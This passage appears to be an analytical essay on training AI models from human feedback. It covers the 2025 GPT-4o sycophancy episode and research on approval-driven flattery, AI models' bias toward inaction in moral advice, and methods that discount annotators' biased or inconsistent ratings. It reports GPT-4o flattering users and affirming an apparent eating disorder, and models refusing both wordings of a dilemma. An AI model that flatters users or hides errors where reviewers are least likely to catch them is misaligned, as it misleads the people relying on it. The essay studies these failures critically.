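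That is a reasonable assumption for the agenda's example of code whose behaviour raters can't predict by reading it. Someone can run the code to check whether it deletes the wrong files. If it does, a rater who approved it made a mistake, just as the customers who switched to more expensive electricity tariffs did. The inner rational agent critique gives no reason to leave such an error uncorrected, even when the outcome is hard to observe, as with jailed defendants, provided that the analyst can put honest limits on what the missing outcomes could be.

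The assumption is harder to defend for moral blind spots. To say that a rater has one, a developer needs a moral standard as well as a record of consequences, and people who agree about the consequences may still disagree about the standard. Two bail judges, for example, can agree that a mother of two has a 40 per cent chance of missing her hearing and disagree about whether to jail her. Outcome data don't justify replacing one judge's label with the other's. A developer who does so needs a legal rule or some other public reason, and should state it openly instead of calling the rejected view an error.

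## GPT-4o trained on users' uncorrected approval

A developer with no public standard for overruling people could train on what they say, but the model may learn to flatter them. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used to train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what a user says or implies even when the facts or sound judgement count against it.

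### What OpenAI changed and what it tested

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, gives more detail. In training, several reward signals score each reply for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weights on those signals shape the finished model. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because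 users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI's two posts differ on how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In the first, OpenAI described the ratings as one of the ways it teaches its models, while in the second it said that the April update introduced them as an extra signal. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comment appears in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought the extra reward was new and that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not estimate how much of the flattery came from the ratings alone, so the episode does not isolate the effect of raw feedback.

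Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judged their reaction by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These also measured approval, so if approval was a misleading reward, it was an equally misleading test of the result. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

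OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

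OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings, and in the second it defended them on the grounds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Sometimes, though, users give a correct reply a thumbs-down because it is unwelcome. *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, gives two examples, a program that finds a real bug in someone's code and a scheduling assistant that correctly reports no free slot before Friday. According to the post, the button measures quality and palatability together.

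### From a slight preference to a strong habit

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier research showing that people are more likely to prefer replies that match their views. A model trained on such preferences can become much more biased than its annotators.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out why. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by

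e^(λr)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reply's score and λ is the strength of the optimisation, which is higher when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Annotators prefer the agreeing reply in 55 of 100 comparisons. With a rationality parameter of 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives a score gap of 0.2. The trained model agrees 65 per cent of the time at λ = 10 and 93 per cent at λ = 20, because strong optimisation amplifies the small difference in score.

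The effect also depends on the starting model, and sycophancy grows most easily where its replies were already split between accepting and rejecting the false belief. If the model initially agrees with the belief in only 1 in 1,000 replies, the same training at λ = 10 raises the rate to only about 7 in 1,000.

A reward model can score honesty higher on average and still produce flattery. Suppose every correction scores 1. Most agreeing replies score 0, but one in twenty is so charming that it scores 3, so agreeing replies average 0.15. If the starting model again agrees 20 per cent of the time, mild optimisation at λ = 1 lowers that rate to 15 per cent, but λ = 3 raises it to 83 per cent, nearly all of it from the charming replies. A developer who checked the average scores, or tried a little training first, would have missed the problem. The harm appears only when the optimisation is strong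 enough to find the few replies that win high approval despite their poor quality.

Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every set-up they tested. They propose penalising agreement just enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply similar reasoning to AI systems that do safety research which people find hard to check. They argue that training for approval leaves mistakes concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. For instance, suppose a model makes 100 errors of a kind that reviewers catch nine times in ten and 100 of a kind they catch one time in ten. If training removes every error they catch, 100 remain, and 90 of those are the kind they usually miss. The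 reviewers then see far fewer mistakes, so they have less reason to look for the rest.

This argument is about future research systems and is not based on measurements of chatbots, but it applies well to flattery. Someone who holds a false belief is less likely to notice that a reply confirming it is wrong. With thumbs ratings, the person judging such a reply is therefore the one it is most likely to mislead.

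### A learner with a mistaken theory of its users

Sycophancy can also persist when users prefer honesty. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) imagine a learner that can either agree with a user's false belief or correct it. If the learner estimates that agreement wins approval with probability θ, it assumes that a correction wins approval with probability 1 − θ.

Suppose users approve of 80 per cent of corrections and 60 per cent of agreeing replies. A learner that always agrees gets 60 per cent approval, infers that corrections would get only 40 per cent, and keeps agreeing. If it always corrects, it gets 80 per cent approval, infers that agreement would get 20 per cent, and keeps correcting. If it mixes the two, it rates agreement higher once more than three quarters of its replies agree. Always correcting is the only stable outcome if users approve of corrections more than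 half the time and of agreement less than half the time. If both rates are below half, the learner keeps switching between agreeing and correcting.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six families of language models, over 100 combinations of approval rates. They put a record of recent replies and simulated rewards into the prompt instead of retraining the models, and the models' behaviour broadly followed the predicted pattern. This is reasonable evidence that language models can fall into the trap when they learn from such a record. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, since an ordinary reward model scores each reply separately and can represent users who like both. The trap is easier to imagine with thumbs ratings, because the user rates one reply and nobody finds out how they would have rated the other.

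The users in this example have made no mistake. They approve of corrections more often than of agreement. The learner goes wrong because its model of them is too simple, so correcting their ratings would be the wrong fix.

### Moral advice more biased than people's

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with people in four studies. In the first, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models considered 22 problems. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, these were 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine conflicts between self-interest and the common good, such as saving water in a drought. Two more studies, with 474 and 491 people, repeated the comparison with reworded dilemmas and everyday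 ones adapted from Reddit.

In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and the wording of a question swayed them more. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives some of the numbers. When asked about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25 per cent of the time, on average, when it meant doing nothing. Switching between "should I do this?" and "should I not do this?" changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. It changed the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, because they tended to say no to both.

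It is debatable whether favouring inaction is an error, since many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Answering "no" to both wordings is a clearer failure, because someone on an important call whose roommate needs help can't follow advice not to leave the call and not to stay on it. The contradiction doesn't show which answer was wrong, though, and a rater who sees only one wording can't notice it. Maier told Dolan that asking people what they think of the replies is therefore not enough to detect such biases, and that developers need to test for inconsistency directly.

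In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version tuned to be a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version with only initial training on text showed neither, nor did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. If that result holds up, training on what people choose need not produce these biases, but training a model to be a good chatbot can. Chatbot tuning usually involves example replies as well as ratings, so we can't attribute the whole effect to raw feedback, and the comparison covers only one family of models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) argue in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* that models' cognitive biases originate in initial training and that later tuning shifts them.

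### Building a human distortion in on purpose

Keeping a human bias can also help. The doctor's formula removed the decision weights that make people overrate small probabilities, but Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, added such distortions to training. They wanted to know why online training, in which the model keeps producing new replies for scoring, works better than cheaper offline training on a fixed set of replies.

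Part of their answer concerns clipping, a limit on how far one training step can change the probability of an output. Engineers introduced it to keep training stable, but Liu and colleagues proved that it also reproduces a bias in how people perceive probability. Their method, humanline, adds uneven limits of this kind to existing training methods and regularly updates the older version of the model used as a reference point.

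According to Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human*, an offline model beat GPT-4 Turbo at following instructions just over 15 per cent of the time without humanline and about 25 per cent of the time with it, matching online training. On 500 mathematics problems, humanline and online training both reached about 59 per cent, but humanline sampled new training data 64 times less often and in some cases ran more than six times faster.

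The mathematics result is more convincing than the instruction-following result, because mathematical answers are objectively right or wrong, while a reward model scored the instruction-following. It shows that a distortion considered a defect under expected utility theory can be harmless, or even useful, in training. But the researchers say only that the match with online training was regular in their experiments, not that it is guaranteed, and they present prospect theory as just one possible explanation. Another set of uneven limits that doesn't resemble human psychology might work equally well.

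Humanline does not justify the GPT-4o update either, because it changes how strongly training responds to likely and unlikely outputs and does not address whether users are right to like being agreed with. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests keeping or removing each bias according to how well it performs in the world. This rule is workable for mathematics but harder to apply to advice about a quarrel with a friend, where people may disagree about what a good result would be.

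### What the flattered user got wrong

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to check a business plan that counts the same revenue twice. ChatGPT praises the figures, and the user clicks thumbs-up. That rating is a mistake by an objective standard, because the total is wrong however the user feels about it. It probably also meets Bernheim's narrower test, since the user believed a false reply and would presumably have rated it differently after seeing the error. A developer could discount such ratings, perhaps using a second language model to flag them, without assuming that users have an inner rational agent. Shapira and colleagues likewise count only agreement with false beliefs as sycophancy, though they note that other researchers include emotional validation and excessive praise.

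Now suppose two replies both point out the double counting, and the user prefers the one that first acknowledges how much work went into the plan. This preference isn't obviously a mistake, since the user has understood both replies and likes to hear bad news kindly. A developer who discounted it would have to assume that the user's real self cares only about the figures, which is the kind of assumption Infante and colleagues object to.

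Praise can fall between these cases. A reply that calls a dull story brilliant can't be checked against a bill or a court record, but a developer could show the model the same story without saying who wrote it. If the praise disappears, it depended on the author rather than the story, and an author deciding whether to send the story to a publisher has received bad information.

The affirmations about hunger are harder to describe as a user's mistake. Someone with an eating disorder who asked for them would have received what they requested, and might have approved. They might reject the reply after recovering, much as Joe condemned the cake at the mirror. OpenAI has good reason to refuse such requests because starvation harms people, and it can say so openly without claiming that the user secretly wanted a refusal.

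OpenAI's plan to favour long-term satisfaction has a similar limit. It prioritises the user's later opinion, which makes sense when the user has since lived with the results of an impulsive decision. But a user who never discovers the double counting may stay satisfied for a long time, so their later opinion can't replace checking the sum.

A thumbs-up records only that one person liked one reply. The person who clicked it did not ask the model to agree more often, with them or with anyone else. The developer decides what the click means and how heavily to weigh it against other signals, and OpenAI accepted that interpreting feedback correctly was its own responsibility. A developer can therefore fail to respect users' judgement even if it leaves every rating uncorrected. For example, someone who asks whether it is safe to stop taking a medicine wants to know whether it is safe. If the model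 answers yes because people tend to like that answer, it fails to give them what they asked for.

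## A language model that discounts annotators' biased answers

Horter and colleagues use a language model to find misleading answers so that developers can discount them before training on them. They apply preference purification directly to AI training data. They assume that people "hold true preferences" that a bias can obscure, and they try to recover those preferences.

The opening example is Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem. People read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. If annotators make it when they compare a chatbot's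 replies, an ordinary reward model learns to give the fallacious reply a higher score.

### From a suspicion to a weight

A language model, here called the detector, reads the question, the possible answers and the annotator's choice. It estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a bias. A formula then turns D into a rationality parameter for that one comparison:

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

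The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how abruptly it falls. The developer trains the reward model with a separate β for each comparison and otherwise follows ordinary RLHF.

| Estimated chance of bias, D | β with k = 10, θ = 0.5 | β with k = 30, θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The middle column shows a mild version of the method. The last column uses the settings that Horter and colleagues chose for their larger experiment, which make β almost all-or-nothing. In practice, this is close to deleting suspect choices, as Bernheim and Rangel proposed.

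The formula can reduce an answer's influence but can't reverse it. Because β never falls below zero, even a heavily discounted vote for the feminist bank teller raises that option's score a little. If every annotator chose it, the reward model would still learn to favour it, but more slowly.

Muting can still change which option a group's answers favor, even though each answer continues to count toward the option the annotator picked. Suppose four annotators answer the Linda question and three of them pick the feminist bank teller. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting scores put that option about 1.1 above the correct one. If the detector lowers β to 0.05 for those three and gives the fourth annotator 0.95, the fourth annotator's answer outweighs the other three and the correct option ends up about 2.5 ahead.

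A single lower β for the whole dataset wouldn't have this effect, because it would weaken all four votes equally. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) had already reported a related limit in simulations. When the simulated people had an optimism bias, estimating their β worked about as well as assuming it was 1.

The detector has to consider which answer a person chose, as well as whether the question tends to mislead people. Otherwise it would discount the vote of someone with statistical training who answers the Linda problem correctly, which Horter and colleagues wanted to keep. Accuracy on their smaller dataset was 54.6 per cent when they set β from the chosen answer, but 9.4 per cent when they set it from the question alone, about the same as with a fixed β.

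### Simulated annotators, three to one

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions that other researchers had written to look for biases in language models. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) provides 30,000 tests of 30 biases in business decisions. Malberg and colleagues ask people not to train models on their tests, but they gave Horter and colleagues permission to do so. Horter and colleagues left out the tests of stereotyping, which they consider a social bias, leaving 29 biases.

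For each question, the researchers kept one answer that they treated as correct and one that showed the bias. They then generated four comparisons without human annotators, making the biased answer win three times and the correct answer once. On the larger dataset, the detector was a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which identified the more biased answer in 82.2 per cent of pairs. On the smaller dataset, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking was the detector and identified it in 98 per cent.

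On the larger dataset, the finished model gave the correct answer 67.6 per cent of the time. The same model without this training scored 42.4 per cent, and models trained with a fixed β scored about 1.8 per cent, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. With a fixed β, training turned a three-to-one majority in the data into near unanimity in the model's answers, much as it turns a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit.

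The gain depended on how many of the simulated answers were biased:

| Biased answers for each correct one | Correct with β fixed at 1 | Correct with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The models chose between two answers, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The untrained model did worse than that, and with five biased answers for each correct one, the adjusted model did only slightly better. On the smaller dataset, the adjusted model scored 49.2 per cent, far above the 9 or 10 per cent that a fixed β produced but no better than guessing. It beat the untrained model by 8.3 percentage points, but the test had only 21 questions, too few to rule out luck.

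A second base model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent on the larger dataset. The original model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Judging by this one test, the training doesn't seem to have damaged the model's general abilities.

Results varied widely around the average of 67.6 per cent, depending on whether the detector could recognise the type of bias. The detector was over 85 per cent accurate on 21 of the 29 types, and on each of those the adjusted model beat the fixed-β model by more than 80 points. On four types the detector was below 55 per cent accurate, close to chance, and the adjusted model's gain was at most one point.

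Horter and colleagues find the four failures somewhat reassuring, because a detector that was effectively guessing did no further harm. But the fixed-β model was right so rarely that it could not have got much worse. The finished model was probably much worse than the untrained model on those four types, since it had learned the simulated annotators' biases with almost no filtering. A developer would need to know which biases the detector can recognise before relying on it to clean the data.

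### Which of these answers are wrong

Everything so far takes the answer key for granted. Whether a muted answer was really a mistake depends on what makes the other answer correct, and this varies greatly between types of bias. They can be sorted roughly as follows:

| What makes an answer count as biased | Types of bias |
|---|---|
| It breaks a rule of logic or probability | Conjunction fallacy, gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, neglect of base rates if the question gives enough information |
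| It doesn't fit the same person's answer to another version of the question | Framing effect, endowment effect, hyperbolic discounting |
| It gives weight to something that, on a contested view, should count for less or for nothing | Loss aversion, sunk costs, in-group bias, negativity bias |

Conjunction questions have a right answer whatever the annotator cares about. One from Zhong and colleagues asks whether eight-letter words with "e" as the sixth letter are more common than eight-letter words ending in "-ness". Every eight-letter word ending in "-ness" has "e" as its sixth letter, so the "-ness" words can't be more common. Their gambler's fallacy questions also have a right answer. If each draw in a game has a 1 per cent chance of winning a rare card, a player who has lost 99 times still has a 1 per cent chance on the next draw. An annotator who read "bank teller" in the Linda problem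 as "bank teller who isn't a feminist" would have misunderstood the question, which is another good reason not to train on the answer.

Questions about base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with, also have a right answer when they supply enough numbers, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate exactly how far new evidence should change the odds. *CogBias* (2026), a separate set of tests, checks base-rate answers against Bayes' rule and conjunction answers against the rule that people break in Linda's case. It also cites research in which people neglected base rates less when the problem used natural frequencies, such as "3 people in 100". If people change their answers when the facts are stated more clearly, it is reasonable to think that they had misunderstood the problem.

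But an answer key can get base rates wrong too. In another question from Zhong and colleagues, a technology company's staff is 35 per cent engineers and 65 per cent salespeople, and an employee has won its technology innovation contest. The key gives "Sales Department" as the winner's likely department. That would be right for an employee picked at random, but engineers are presumably better at technology contests. If each engineer is three times as likely to win as each salesperson, the odds that the winner is an engineer are 105 to 65, a probability of about 62 per cent.

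GPT-4 chose the engineering department for roughly this reason, which was wrong according to the answer key. After a general warning about cognitive bias, it replied that it wasn't sure, a sensible answer given how little information the question contains. It chose sales, the answer in the key, only after a prompt that named the base-rate fallacy. A detector that agreed with the key on this question would discount the annotators who had reasoned well.

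Framing questions have no such independent answer. Malberg and colleagues present the same statistic in a positive and a negative form and ask for a rating out of seven each time. A manager might give a supplier 6 when 90 per cent of deliveries arrive on time and 4 when 10 per cent arrive late. These ratings are inconsistent, but he could make them consistent by giving 4, 5 or 6 both times. Their test of the endowment effect compares the price at which someone would sell a thing with the price they would pay for it, so it raises the same difficulty as the coffee mugs. Most of their scores measure a gap between two answers, whereas an annotator usually supplies only one. To label that one answer biased, a detector needs a standard for what the answer to both versions should be.

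For loss aversion, even the usual theory of rationality doesn't support the answer key. The test, as Malberg and colleagues print it, offers a choice between a certain gain and a gamble with an even chance of losing the same amount or winning more than twice as much. Suppose the certain gain is $100. A gamble that wins $250 or loses $100 pays $75 on average, so someone who takes the certain $100 does better on average but still counts as loss averse. The gamble pays more on average only if the prize is above $300.

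Even then, taking the $100 is consistent with expected utility theory, because extra money may matter less to a person the more they have. The test therefore uses a stricter rule, that people should maximise their average winnings. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), which draws partly on the same work, explicitly adopts this rule for its own loss aversion test, counting a model as biased if it rejects a gamble with a positive average payoff because of the possible loss.

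A company could reasonably impose that rule on its managers. A manager who makes a hundred such choices a year will probably earn more by taking every gamble with the higher average payoff, and the shareholders may not care how much the manager dislikes losing. Since these tests are set in business, this could justify the answer key in many of them. But the company would be setting a standard for its employees, as New York does for its bail judges. A chatbot trained on the result may also advise people deciding what to do with their only savings.

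Sunk costs raise a different problem, because sound reasoning and bias can lead to the same answer. In a question from Zhong and colleagues, a company has spent $8 million on a project and must decide whether to spend another $4 million to finish it, for an expected profit of $7 million. The standard advice is to ignore the $8 million because it is gone either way. If the $7 million is the profit before subtracting the final $4 million, finishing gains the company $3 million, so the advice favours finishing unless the company has a better use for the money. An annotator who says "finish" may have worked this out, or may be unable to accept the loss of the $8 million. A detector given only the answer can't distinguish the two reasons.

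A few of the questions are about what people want. In one, someone who seldom uses virtual-reality glasses is told about Apple's $3,500 pair and a lighter rival that costs $2,000 less, then asked which they would consider buying. Apple's price may make the rival look like a bargain, so the question appears under anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first number one hears. But a person who chooses the rival has stated a preference, and nobody else is in a good position to call it false.

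Zhong and colleagues don't think every bias should be removed. They argue that some shortcuts help with decisions, and they let models answer "I am not sure". Given this option and a warning that named the relevant bias, GPT-4 declined to answer 40 per cent of the questions and got 93.5 per cent of the rest right. However, their answer key never counts "not sure" as correct, and Horter and colleagues' two-answer format removes the option. As in the cafeteria example, a method that could leave some pairs unranked would represent cases such as the glasses more accurately.

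### Scoring the method with its own standard

Horter and colleagues used the answer key at every stage of the larger experiment, though they did not train the detector itself on correct answers. They used the key to set which answer the simulated annotators mostly favoured, and later to grade the finished model. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct answers from biased ones. Finally, they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types that the detector scored backwards, and they reversed its scores for those types.

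If someone had swapped the labels for loss aversion, so that the cautious choice counted as correct and the gamble as biased, the simulated annotators would mostly favour the gamble. The 20 examples would show that the detector had the bias backwards, and reversing its scores would correct this. The model should then learn caution about as well as it had learned to gamble. A high score for the model therefore doesn't show whether the original labels were right, because the method would probably have done equally well with the opposite ones.

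The experiment is still useful when the answer key has independent support. Logic settles the question about words ending in "-ness", so a method that recovers the right answer when three of four annotators get it wrong is valuable. For loss aversion, the same result shows only that a developer can train a model to follow a chosen rule despite contrary data, which is worth knowing but doesn't establish what people prefer.

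A program generated the biased training answers from the answer key, so no one's preferences were behind them. Horter and colleagues nevertheless describe the data as failing to match people's "true underlying preferences".

Real annotators could provide better evidence. A developer could collect their answers, have the detector flag the suspicious ones, and show each annotator the supposed error along with the best case for their original choice. Most people would probably withdraw a conjunction error once they saw it. If most of them still chose a guaranteed $100, the developer would have good reason to stop discounting that answer. Some people might change their minds merely to please the researcher, so the developer should also challenge some unflagged answers for comparison.

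A chatbot could conduct part of this conversation. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes a trial in which one version of a chatbot called Pip had instructions to get participants to think more deeply about the problem and their preferences, without giving them the answer. This approach leaves the final choice with the person, whereas the detector changes the weight of an answer without the annotator knowing.

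### The defence against paternalism

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a "risk of paternalism" in letting a language model decide what is true despite what people explicitly said. They reply that they reinterpret feedback only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

That reply works for conjunctions, where the experiments reveal a mistake that anyone can check. For loss aversion and framing, the experiments show only that people depart from a model of rational choice, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't settle whether departing from it is a mistake.

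The reply also describes the method inaccurately. The detector discounts annotators who gave the answer it classifies as biased, not everyone who answers in a situation known to cause bias. The researchers' own results show that discounting everyone in those situations would achieve almost nothing. If two annotators face the same gamble under the same conditions, the one who agrees with the key keeps a full vote and the other loses nearly all of hers. That is fair when one of them has made an error in logic, but when they differ only in how much they mind losing $100, it amounts to selecting annotators for their agreement with a theory.

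The researchers also cite evidence that people sometimes want a machine to follow the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording. Someone who misspeaks or misreads a question wants this, but a person who says she would take the certain $100 has normally said what she means.

A better defence is based on the model's effect on its users. Horter and colleagues argue that people rely on shortcuts because they have little time, and that a language model isn't under the same pressure. They add that developers shouldn't unthinkingly pass these habits on to a system whose advice many users will accept with little questioning. This argument doesn't depend on annotators having true preferences. A developer is responsible for what its model tells users, so it can refuse to teach the model mistakes about probability even if every annotator sincerely believes them.

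The argument is strongest for errors that come from haste. It doesn't cover a dislike of losses that someone would still have after thinking it over at length, and correcting for that dislike risks paternalism toward users as well as annotators. Suppose a user asks whether to keep $5,000 she can't afford to lose or stake it on an even chance of $16,000 or nothing. A model that had learned to treat caution as a bias might tell her to take the gamble, because it pays $8,000 on average. Her advice would come from a model whose developer had removed the views of annotators who felt as she does.

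## Annotators who give different answers to the same question

Asking an annotator the same question twice is a simpler check than comparing each answer with known biases, as the detector did. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

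Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from cases like this that many of the answers used in training don't express a preference. They complain that developers have spent years refining how they combine annotators' answers but have hardly asked whether those answers are preferences. Infante and colleagues raised a similar doubt with an imaginary cafeteria customer, but repeated ratings let us look for such cases in real feedback.

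### Answers from people with no opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on surveys that had asked the same people the same political questions months apart. On several issues, their earlier and later answers were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have no opinion and to have answered only because they were asked. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later research suggesting that people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

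Non-attitudes differ from noise and bias because the annotator has no underlying score to recover. An annotator who thinks a reply deserves 70 might give it 65 one day and 75 the next, which is noise, and a developer could hope to recover the 70 by averaging her scores. If she always gives it 80 because it is long, that is bias, and the developer could hope to recover the 70 by subtracting the effect of length. A non-attitude is a version of the completeness gap. Joe had good reasons on both sides, but a non-attitude often arises because the annotator has hardly any reasons on either side, as when rating "Hi there!"

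A reward model will still produce scores when annotators give different answers to the same question. Suppose annotators have no preference between two greetings but pick the one on the left 60 per cent of the time, and the same greeting always appears on the left. With β = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that greeting a score about 0.4 higher than the other.

Setting β = 0 seems right for an annotator who answers every question at random. But an annotator who has no view about greetings may have firm views about politics, and a single β for that person would give too much weight to their answers about greetings or too little to their answers about politics.

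### Repeated ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked at PRISM and at PluriHarms, in which people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to a chatbot is. They searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
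| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These rates are less reliable than they look. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs one counts: an appendix to the same paper gives 54.9 per cent at the same similarity threshold, from a pool of 43,933 pairs. Similar items can also deserve different scores. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same reply as well as the same prompt, and annotators are supposed to score different replies differently. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 comparisons involved requests that the researchers thought differed in harmfulness, so an annotator could count as inconsistent for noticing the difference.

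The stricter tests are more convincing. In 44 PRISM cases the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical, yet the same person's scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases by hand and classed 25 as non-attitudes, all about pleasantries or simple facts, and 14 as constructed preferences, which are judgements people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. In four cases the annotator seemed not to have read the reply, and in one the annotator seemed to have a real opinion that hadn't settled.

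The researchers sorted the cases by their own view of whether anybody could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were almost bound to end up among the non-attitudes. The annotator who gave "Hi there!" three different scores may have been reacting to the rest of each conversation. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases, the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

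The test of wording used three pairs of PluriHarms requests that a single researcher had judged equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of 281 comparisons, an annotator's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The two requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the group's average, and hiring more annotators wouldn't remove that shift. In another pair, about finding security flaws in software, nearly as many people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the changes cancelled out, as noise does, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. The software requests were arguably not equivalent, since one ruled out exploiting the flaws and the other asked for detailed steps.

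### A stricter verdict from half the annotators

Few datasets contain repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't need them. They group requests by topic, such as self-harm or privacy. They divide the variance of an annotator's scores within a topic by the variance expected if the same number of her scores came from random topics. A ratio near 1 means that knowing the topic does little to help predict her score. On average, the ratio was clearly below 1, so annotators' scores did depend partly on topic.

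Annotators with below-median ratios rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did. This difference affects which requests a safety system treats as harmful. The researchers simulated majority votes by panels of five annotators on each request. They report that filtering out the annotators with high ratios changed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. Their appendix lists 17 changed verdicts with only the low-ratio half and 11 with only the high-ratio half. These counts are hard to match to that percentage.

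The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Suppose one annotator scores five requests about drugs at 90 each, while another gives 90 to the requests about making drugs and 10 to those about treating an overdose. If their other scores are alike, the second annotator has a higher ratio and a lower average, but only because she distinguished between the requests. A developer who filtered out people like her would make the model stricter without anyone deciding that it should be. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by their diagnostics would improve a reward model.

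### Four ways to end up with two answers

An annotator who answers the same question differently on two occasions may have made a slip. Something the data don't record, such as her instructions, may have changed in between. She may have formed a preference on the spot each time, or had no preference at all. Each explanation implies something different about what she would do next and about how training should treat her answers.

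| Explanation | Evidence for it | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She withdraws one answer when she sees both, and makes similar errors on items with an obvious answer | Correct or delete the wrong answer |
| Hidden context | Her answers agree whenever the unrecorded fact is the same | Record the fact and give it to the reward model |
| Preference formed on the spot | Her answers follow the wording or the order, and she can defend each one | Ask about each quality separately, and don't assume the answer holds in other contexts |
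| No preference | Her answers follow no pattern, and she picks "no view" when she can | Leave the pair unranked |

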